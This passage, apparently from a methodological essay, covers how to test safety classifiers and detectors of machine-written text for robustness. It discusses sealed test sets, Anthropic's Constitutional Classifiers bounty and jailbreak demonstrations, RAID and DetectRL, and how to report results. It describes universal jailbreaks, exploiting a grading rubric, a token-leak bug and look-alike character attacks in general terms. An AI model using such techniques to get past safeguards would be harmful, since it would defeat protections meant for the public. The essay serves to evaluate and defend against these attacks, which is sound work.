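A classifier with a true rate of 92% satisfies the claim but would fail the test about half the time. One with a true rate of 84%, the current version's average accuracy on unfamiliar families, would almost never pass. The false-positive limit is also demanding, since a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of altered harmless messages has only a 79% chance of meeting it. If the company finds these risks too high, it can collect more messages or make a weaker claim, but it has to decide before it sees the result.

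The plan should also settle likely disputes. Reviewers should finish checking the labels of the altered messages before the classifier runs. The plan should list the technical faults, such as a server crash, that would justify a second run. Otherwise the team may look for faults only after a bad result.

### Restricting access and scoring once

A custodian outside the development team keeps the test, much as a separate group does for Google's assurance evaluations. The engineers hand over a finished classifier with its threshold already set, and the custodian runs it and returns only the figures listed in the plan. The custodian can also record a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code that would change if anyone edited a message. Publishing the hash early lets outsiders confirm later that the company used the test it had prepared.

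Test messages can leak into training through server logs, which are easy to overlook. If the classifier runs on the company's ordinary servers, they may store every test message, and next month's training data may come from those logs. The custodian needs a separate server or a rule that keeps test traffic out of training.

The custodian scores the classifier once. If the classifier flags only 540 of the 600 harmful messages, the company can report the measured 90%, with a margin of error, and say that the classifier missed the pass mark. The company can't adjust the classifier and rerun the test until the classifier flags 553.

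The 60 missed messages are then worth reading, because they are failures on material the engineers had never seen. Once the engineers use them to improve the classifier, the test becomes part of the development suite, and the next robustness claim needs a new test. A company that plans three releases should prepare three sealed sets at the start, or keep collecting messages as it goes.

### Internal sets, outside suites and adaptive attackers

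A sealed test set made by the company can show whether the classifier meets a stated rate, but it is unlikely to contain a trick that nobody at the company has thought of. Outsiders can help find such tricks, either by building their own fixed suite or by attacking the classifier directly and adapting as they learn.

| Test | What it can reveal | Main cost | Where its independence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
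| Sealed internal set | Error rates on new messages of an expected kind | Labelling, and messages that the engineers can't train on | The company designs the test and can keep the result to itself |
| Outside team's fixed suite | Weaknesses the company overlooked; comparisons with other classifiers | A fee, unless the suite already exists | The suite may use public data that the classifier trained on; the developer often pays |
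| Open-ended test by adaptive attackers | Whether skilled people can get past this particular classifier | Many hours of skilled work, prizes and grading | The developer may choose the attackers, limit their time and access, and grade their results |

An external evaluator paid a fixed fee may avoid embarrassing the client in the hope of another contract. Prizes for successful attacks give testers a reason to expose failures, but only until they win the prize. Anthropic's testers, for example, earned their money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

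The classifier may also have trained on part of an outside suite if, say, half the prompts came from well-known public datasets. The company should ask for the sources and let the outside team check for overlap with the training data, so that the company doesn't have to see the test.

Finding no successful attacks is weaker evidence when the attackers had limited time or access. Attackers who see the classifier's score after every attempt learn faster than those who see only whether it flagged the message. A team that finds no successful attack in two weeks might have found one with a third week.

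The developer's right to withhold results is harder to allow for, since readers can't see what is missing. If a company commissions four tests and publishes only the best one, the report can mislead readers even if everything in it is true. Google's guidance on external evaluations has no legal force and leaves open who should pay the evaluators, how much access they should get and who decides on publication. The company should settle these terms in the contract before testing begins. At a minimum, the evaluators should be free to publish whatever they find after a fixed delay for engineers to repair serious faults.

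Fixed suites remain useful even for a company that can afford skilled attackers. They allow paired comparisons between classifiers, and anyone with the suite can repeat the run, whereas an adaptive campaign cannot be repeated exactly.

A fixed suite can't show what happens when attackers respond to the classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They argue that existing fixed suites are small enough for developers to overfit to, and that real attacks will differ from the examples in them. A near-perfect score on such a suite is therefore poor evidence of how the classifier will perform against attackers who adapt. It can support a narrower claim about attackers who reuse the suite's attacks, which may well be worth making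 because copying an attack takes much less skill than inventing one.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published results from both fixed and adaptive tests of its safety classifiers, so the two kinds of test can be compared. In the system Sharma and colleagues describe, one classifier evaluates the user's message and another evaluates Claude's reply as it appears. Anthropic trained both on conversations that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

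The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that each get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because an untrained person would need reliable help with many separate steps to make a weapon.

Anthropic reported three main tests. The paper covers the first two, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanies it, adds the public demonstration:

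| | Bounty programme | Synthetic suite | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Improved version for chemical weapons | Version for chemical weapons |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size | 183 active testers, about 4,700 hours | About 10,000 prompts | 339 testers, about 3,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | One universal jailbreak |

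#### The developers' own suite

Sharma and colleagues built the synthetic suite by combining published jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic staff had found against prototypes, and text transformations. They removed prompts that failed even against a version of Claude trained only to be helpful. Against the normal version of Claude, 86% of the prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

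Some of the suite's transformations had also been used to alter the training data, so the researchers set apart 5,681 prompts made with attacks and transformations not used on that data. This is a proper split by operation. However, they also chose the thresholds to catch as much of the jailbreak dataset as possible within limits on false positives. If they included the 5,681 prompts when choosing the thresholds, those prompts would have to be graded "tuned on" in a use record.

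The split was also a weaker test for the classifier that reads Claude's replies than for the one that reads users' messages. The reply classifier did better on the held-out prompts than on the rest. Sharma and colleagues point out that the transformations were new to the message classifier, but the replies they led to weren't necessarily unfamiliar to the reply classifier. They also think the unusual prompts made Claude's replies worse and therefore more suspicious. A team with several classifiers needs to check whether a test is new to each one.

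The number of prompts also overstates the evidence, because they all target the same ten questions. The paper's error bars treat every prompt as independent. In the bounty programme, the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30, so results depend on the question. A suite with ten different questions might have given a noticeably different percentage.

#### The bounty programme

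For the bounty programme, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. For most of the programme, testers could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

A language model graded the answers using a rubric for each question. Anthropic built each rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer would cover, from the answers of models without safeguards. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half the average of those unguarded answers. The synthetic suite required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics, but also checked that it was harmful and addressed the question. Kaur notes that a measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so success rates under these two rules aren't directly comparable.

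None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report passed on more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. The estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, comes from usage logs adjusted to match testers' own accounts. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour.

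The testers also found faults outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. Running the classifier on stored messages would not have exposed this error. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the rubric with answers that matched its points but would have been of little practical use, so the success counts are probably somewhat too high as a measure of real harm.

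Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the goal on his blog because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The nine reports show that the prototype had gaps by that standard. Whether they matter depends on the claim. If a weapon takes dozens of steps to build, help with a few of them may not be enough. On the invented company's platform, every threat that gets through does harm by itself, so the company should count partial successes.

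Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different systems. About 14% succeeded against Claude with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers on. The improved classifiers did better still, but no tester had tried to break them, and the researchers caution that those results may not be representative. An adaptive attacker's recorded prompts are a fixed suite when replayed against a new version.

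#### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons. Anthropic didn't say in its post whether this was exactly the version that had scored 4.4%. It didn't change the classifiers during the demonstration, so all the testers tried to get past the same version.

A five-day test would have missed all four participants who passed all eight questions, because they did so on the sixth and seventh days. One used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal, and another used one it considered borderline.

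The classifiers stopped most attacks in both the synthetic suite and the demonstration, but the results differed on universal jailbreaks. No single transformation in the suite got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. In the demonstration, participants could learn from their failures and found a universal jailbreak within a week.

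The 4.4% could not have ruled this out. If every attempt at one question had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good attacker's chances improve with practice.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Testers learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. In normal use, Anthropic could also investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers after a breach. The automatic grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, though Anthropic found regrading would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

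### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later versions of the system and compares four designs through bounty programmes with eight forbidden questions. It defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

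| Design | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 at half detail |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 at half detail |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None at full detail |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None at half detail |

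In the two-stage version, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final version uses an activation probe for the first stage and averages the scores of the probe and a larger classifier for the second.

The final version has the lowest rate, but the evidence that it is better than the oldest design is weak. It received 22% of the queries that testers sent to those two systems, so if both had the same true rate, it would account for at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they had the same true rate as the oldest design, a split at least that favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time, which is stronger evidence. Both calculations treat each vulnerability as a separate discovery, but one tester may have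 reported several related ones.

The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort. Testers of the final version made about 114 attempts per estimated hour, so they probably automated some of them, and an attacker may learn less from a thousand automated attempts than from ten careful ones. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two designs by replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with their rubrics, and paying relatively more for universal attacks. These changes probably helped the testers, which would make the newer designs look worse than they are, but the new questions could have been harder or easier.

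The researchers also used a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming. They split the data by author, including only testers whose exchanges had never been used to train the classifiers. But they used this set to compare training methods and to find the best weights for combining two classifiers, so it was a development suite. Tuning the weights probably biased the result only slightly for the combination they adopted, since equal weights did almost as well.

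Comparing the many variants with human attackers would have been impractical, since testing the final version alone took an estimated 1,736 hours. Results on the fixed set favoured combining a probe with a larger classifier, and human testers also found the fewest vulnerabilities per query in a system built that way. However, the attack success rates on the fixed set did not indicate how many hours a person would need to break the system.

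Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular human red-teaming as well. Their results also show that the choice of testers matters. Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for it.

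Bounty programmes like these are only partly external. The attackers came from outside, but Anthropic wrote the questions, set the prizes, ran the grader and decided what to publish. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system. They don't give separate results for any of the three, so readers can't tell which versions each one tested or how often its attacks succeeded.

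## Publishing operations and severities so that others can check

Gaps like these are common in published safety results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None of the nine included the information needed to correct for related trials.

Even exact counts can leave the most important rate unknown. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, but a user receives only one, so the most important rate is the share of individual responses that were harmful. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, that share was between 4 and 20 of 1,640, or 0.24 to 1.2%.

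### A summary line and a full entry

The company in the invented example could announce that its classifier is "95% robust", which matches its own count on the suite, but from that figure alone a reader couldn't repeat the test or find out what it covered. The table below is a full entry for one of the suite's fifty cells. A cell is one operation at one severity, applied to all 1,000 base messages.

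| Field | Entry | Question that "95% robust" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Typing errors: in each chosen word, replace one random letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | What did the testers do to the messages? |
| Severity | 4 of 5: 20% of words, chosen at random | How strong was the alteration? |
| Code and seed | Script version 3, seed 4101 | Would a rerun produce the same messages? |
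| Base messages | Numbers 1–1,000 in a published list, with sources | Could another classifier have trained on them? |
| Label check | Two reviewers read 100 altered messages without seeing the classifier's decisions; 2 threats had become unreadable | Are the correct labels still correct? |
| Classifier | Version 14, with a hash of its file | Is this the version in use? |
| Threshold | 0.5 in every cell | Did the testers refit it for each operation? |
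| Harmful messages | 472 of 500 flagged | How many threats got through? |
| Harmless messages | 12 of 500 flagged | How many innocent writers would it affect? |
| Dropped operations | Reversed words, because the classifier missed nearly all reversed threats | Did the company leave out bad results? |
| Use in development | Trained on: failures from this suite went into the training data | Had the classifier met these messages before? |

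From the counts for the two classes, readers can work out what would happen on another platform. Suppose 1% of the messages there with this many typing errors are harmful. Out of 10,000 such messages, the classifier would flag about 94 threats and 238 harmless messages, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. Readers could not work this out from the cell's accuracy of 96%. If the company also publishes the score of every message, readers can try other thresholds and compare two classifiers message by message.

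The seed matters because the operation chooses words at random. A severity of 20% alters two words in a ten-word threat. The classifier may catch the threat if those words are "the" and "at" but miss it if one of them is "kill". The same seed can give different results in a different version of the software, so the company should publish the altered messages too if it safely can.

An appendix by Shill and Nandi shows that good reporting can be brief. For the detector Binoculars on RAID, they give the threshold (−0.869) and three counts. At that threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of 720 unaltered human texts that they had not used to set the threshold, 531 of 720 unaltered machine texts, and 886 of 1,440 human texts with invisible characters. From the first count, a reader can calculate that the underlying false-positive rate on similar human texts could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.8%. Shill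 and Nandi promise to release every score, the seeds and the analysis code, but only once their paper is accepted.

### What "severity 4" means

Readers cannot interpret a severity number without the parameter value behind it, and the value is more informative if they know why the testers chose it. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that alters camera images to test driver-assistance systems. For each of the tool's 38 basic operations, three people independently increased the strength until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The researchers set the maximum just below the point the three agreed on and divided the range beneath it into five equal steps.

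They also inspected every operation and left unrealistic ones, such as vertical flips and changes that removed the road, out of the standard set. During simulated driving, the tool records the parameters, the random seeds and the vehicle's actions so that engineers can replay a failure.

Three assessors is a small number, and equal steps in a parameter aren't necessarily equal steps in difficulty. But anyone who disagrees with the scale can see how to challenge it, which they couldn't if the researchers had published only the numbers 1 to 5.

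### RAID as a published suite

RAID, from which Shill and Nandi drew their texts, is among the best-documented attack suites for text classifiers. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built it from about 15,000 human-written documents in eight subject areas. They had 11 language models write counterparts and then applied 11 attacks. They assumed an attacker who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector.

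The paper defines each attack, and the code is public. For most of the attacks, a program lists every place where it could make a change and then changes a fixed percentage of them, chosen at random with a set seed. The look-alike attack replaces every character for which its list has a substitute. The paraphrase attack uses a program called DIPPER, and the paper gives its settings. The paper also gives the prompts, the settings for generating text and the dates on which the researchers queried the commercial models.

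The RAID paper identifies its GPT-3 model as text-davinci-003 in one place and text-davinci-002 in another. By January 2024, OpenAI no longer offered text-davinci-003, and Cohere, another supplier, doesn't give its model version numbers, so nobody can reliably extend RAID to new subject areas with the same models. For texts from a commercial model, the saved outputs are a more durable record than the procedure for generating them.

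Because RAID includes the texts themselves, other researchers have been able to run tests that its makers did not report. RAID has 6,287,820 texts, exactly 12 times the number of unaltered human and machine documents combined, so it contains the 11 attacked versions of every human text. Shill and Nandi used these versions for their two-sided tests.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) used the links between versions to keep related texts together when splitting the data into tuning, calibration and test sets. Each of its 12,871 human sources went into the same set as its one machine counterpart and 11 attacked versions. The study also measured how much each attack had changed a text. This edit rate is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If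 it takes at least 42 edits to turn a 200-token text into a 210-token text, the edit rate is 20%. RAID has only one strength per attack, so the edit rates give later users a rough severity scale that the original lacks.

Open data also let others find faults in the suite. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) noticed that RAID's machine-written recipes have numbered steps and its human ones don't. A detector can use that difference to classify recipes without learning anything else about machine text. They removed the worst examples of such clues by hand, and the score of a detector trained on the cleaned data fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

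### A labelling error in DetectRL

Shill and Nandi found a more serious fault in DetectRL, the second collection they examined. The DetectRL release includes both the source records and some ready-made splits for training and testing. Each source record holds a human document, a machine document and six attacked variants of each. When Shill and Nandi compared the splits with the source records, they found machine text in about a third of the records labelled "human", both in one evaluation set (336 of 1,008) and in the corresponding training set (10,847 of 32,574).

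Shill and Nandi confirmed the error by tracing the affected records to their sources and measuring how many three-character sequences the texts shared. The source records were correct, so the mistake must have happened when someone built the splits. They sampled from the source records instead, and their program repeats the check on every run.

An error of this size makes the evaluation set nearly useless for measuring false positives. A perfect detector, which scores every machine text above every human one, would appear to have an AUROC of only about 0.83 on this set, because a third of the texts labelled human would score as high as the machine texts. If a tester set the threshold to flag 1% of the texts labelled human, the detector would catch only about 3% of the machine texts.

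The main text of Shill and Nandi's paper describes the error in reverse, as human text labelled as machine text. The appendix is probably right, because it gives the counts and describes the check, and anyone who doubts it can look at DetectRL's public files. If those files had included only the splits, outsiders might have suspected an error but would have struggled to prove it.

### Kaur's template and Mozilla's registry

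Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting a red-team test that found no failures, to be filled in once for each kind of harm and each model. It has 22 fields, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **The test:** the harm and the threat model, the method of attack, and whether one trial is a prompt or a whole campaign.
- **The counts:** trials, failures, responses per prompt, the correlation between related items, and upper bounds with and without a correction for it.
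- **The strength of the evidence:** the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, its power to detect it, and how often the method succeeds against safe and unsafe systems.
- **The reach of the result:** the strongest claim the numbers permit, how closely the prompts resemble real use, and the results on attack families held out of development.

When a test for a very rare harm finds no cases, the strongest claim a developer may make is an upper bound on the harm's rate. The form requires the developer to state that bound instead of writing "we observed no harmful outputs". If the harm is too rare for any affordable benchmark to measure, the developer must say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

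Completing the form requires finding out how often a method succeeds against safe and unsafe systems. This takes extra experiments, which very few laboratories report, so Kaur is optimistic in thinking that completing the form is largely a matter of reporting what laboratories already know. A company testing a classifier would also need to add fields for false alarms, the parameters of each alteration, dropped operations and the use of the test in development.

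A shared format also helps people compare classifiers from different developers. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a registry of scores for guardrails. The registry records each score with the dataset version, the meaning of the labels, the metric, the rule for setting the threshold and the testing software. It ranks two scores together only if all five match. It shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero, and marks whether a number comes from a publication or from the registry's own tests.

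Results on RAID show why the record should include the threshold rule. Dugan and colleagues report that Binoculars catches 79.6% of RAID's unaltered machine texts, while Shill and Nandi report 74%. The first figure uses a threshold that allows 5% false positives and the second uses one that allows 1%. The samples also differ. Without the threshold rules, a table listing both figures would make the detector appear to have got worse.

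The registry also has a field for contamination, meaning that the developer trained the model on the data used to test it. In the documentation's example, a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset has an F1 score of 0.91 on deepset's own dataset, and the field is set to "true". Most published tables lack this valuable warning. But a yes-or-no field for training doesn't clearly cover a suite that developers used to choose a version or threshold, which would count as "tuned on" in a use record.

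RAID's public leaderboard makes a similar division, with a separate listing for detectors whose developers report having trained on RAID. Both systems depend on what developers know and are willing to admit.

### Training on a published suite

When Dugan and colleagues released RAID, they warned that developers were likely to specialise in the kinds of robustness it covers, and so to overfit even without training on its texts. To limit this, they withheld the labels of 10% of the data and planned regular new versions.

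*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* describes a competition whose organisers withheld the test articles but gave entrants RAID's training data, the names of all the generators and subject areas, and the code for the attacks. Nine teams entered 23 detectors over three months. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the two best teams caught 97.7% of the attacked machine-generated texts, compared with 71.3% for Binoculars, the best existing detector.

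One of the two, Pangram, had searched RAID's training data for the machine texts its detector got most wrong, then retrained the detector on those texts and their human counterparts. A use record would list the test articles as "unseen" but the attacks as "trained on". Withholding the articles protected the test against memorisation, though the organisers acknowledge that some teams may have seen the human texts, which came from public datasets. The result is still not evidence about performance on new attacks, and Dugan and colleagues don't claim that it is.

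Exact definitions make it easy to build a repair that fits the published attack too closely. Shill and Nandi compiled a table of 47 look-alike characters to cover the ones in RAID's attack. It restored 99.3% of the characters replaced in RAID, but only 61.8% of those replaced in DetectRL. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports results on RAID's hidden test set for a detector whose clean-up step undoes most of RAID's surface changes. Hiding the test labels can't prevent this kind of overfitting, because the developer needs only the list of attacks.

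Access to the code doesn't guarantee success, however. On average, the detectors in the competition caught only 49.2% of texts with look-alike letters. Even training on the suite has a public benefit, because fewer attackers can use an operation that many developers have learned to handle.

### Helping attackers

Publishing the names of common operations gives attackers little help, because they can find look-alike letters and paraphrasing tools without reading a robustness report. Publishing results for each operation helps them more. If the company reports 97% for typing errors and 86% for translation into another language and back, attackers learn that translation is more likely to work.

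In the RAID results, replacing letters with look-alikes cut Originality.ai's detection rate for machine texts from 85.0% to 9.3%, while GPTZero's rate barely changed, from 66.5% to 66.2%. Dugan and colleagues infer from such differences that a detector would be hard to attack without knowing its type or training data, but their own table makes it easier by showing which alterations work against which detectors.

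Publication also helps the detectors' makers. Dugan says in Penn Engineering's *Detecting machine generated text*, an article on RAID, that Originality.ai contacted the researchers soon after the release and was using RAID to look for weaknesses it hadn't known about. An attacker could have found the 9.3% by trying a few texts, but customers who relied on the detector might never have run that test.

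The case for publishing examples is weaker when a single one can do serious harm. A working jailbreak for chemical-weapons questions is dangerous to publish until the developer has fixed the weakness, and some of the questions may remain dangerous after that. Privacy is another obstacle for a company that moderates messages, since its base messages may come from real users who never agreed to publication.

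### Ways to limit the risks

The company can hold back part of the material in several ways:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the definitions but withhold the messages | Whether the operations give similar results on other messages | Developers can train on the operations; nobody can check the company's labels |
| Publish everything after a delay | Everything, eventually | People rely on the classifier before anyone has checked it |
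| Publish a hash of the sealed test now and the test later | That the company did not change the test after seeing the result | The test may be poor, and the company may have run others |
| Give vetted outsiders access | Everything, on behalf of other readers | The public has to trust the people chosen, and the material may leak |

Withholding the messages does the least harm. If the company publishes its code for typing errors and the five severities, other platforms can apply them to their own messages. But outsiders found DetectRL's error by reading its texts, so they would miss a similar error if the company withheld the messages.

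Delaying publication gives engineers time to fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. But the more often the classifier changes, the more outdated the published material will be. If the company releases a new version every three months and waits six months to publish, readers will always be checking a classifier that is two versions old. The company could reduce this problem by publishing the counts immediately and delaying only the messages.

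Nobody can use a hash to check anything until they see the test. The company could also hash several tests and reveal only the best result. A public log of every hash, with a deadline for the company to report each result, would make any missing result easy to notice.

The company can also publish a separate hash for each message and its label. An outsider then picks 100 messages at random by number, and the company reveals only those messages and their labels, keeping the rest of the test secret. The outsider checks what was revealed against the hashes. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a random 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The company needs to add a secret random string to each message before computing its hash. Otherwise, someone could guess short messages such as "I will kill you", hash the guesses and look for a match.

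Vetted access is the best option for dangerous or private material. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out test sets under controlled access, partly because developers eventually adapt to any public set. As in any external test, testers must be free to publish what they find, and readers need to know who chose the testers.

The company can combine these arrangements. For ordinary operations such as typing errors, it has little reason to hide the code, parameters and counts, and it can keep a sealed set of fresh messages for later tests. It can reserve delayed publication and vetted access for working attacks on weaknesses it hasn't repaired.

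### Checkable but not independent

If the company publishes everything about its suite, an outsider can rerun the classifier and confirm the 47,500 correct labels. But the classifier was trained on failures from those messages, so the suite is still a development suite.

The outsider can learn more by building a new test that avoids the published messages, operations and severities. Publishing them makes that test much easier to build, but someone still has to run it.
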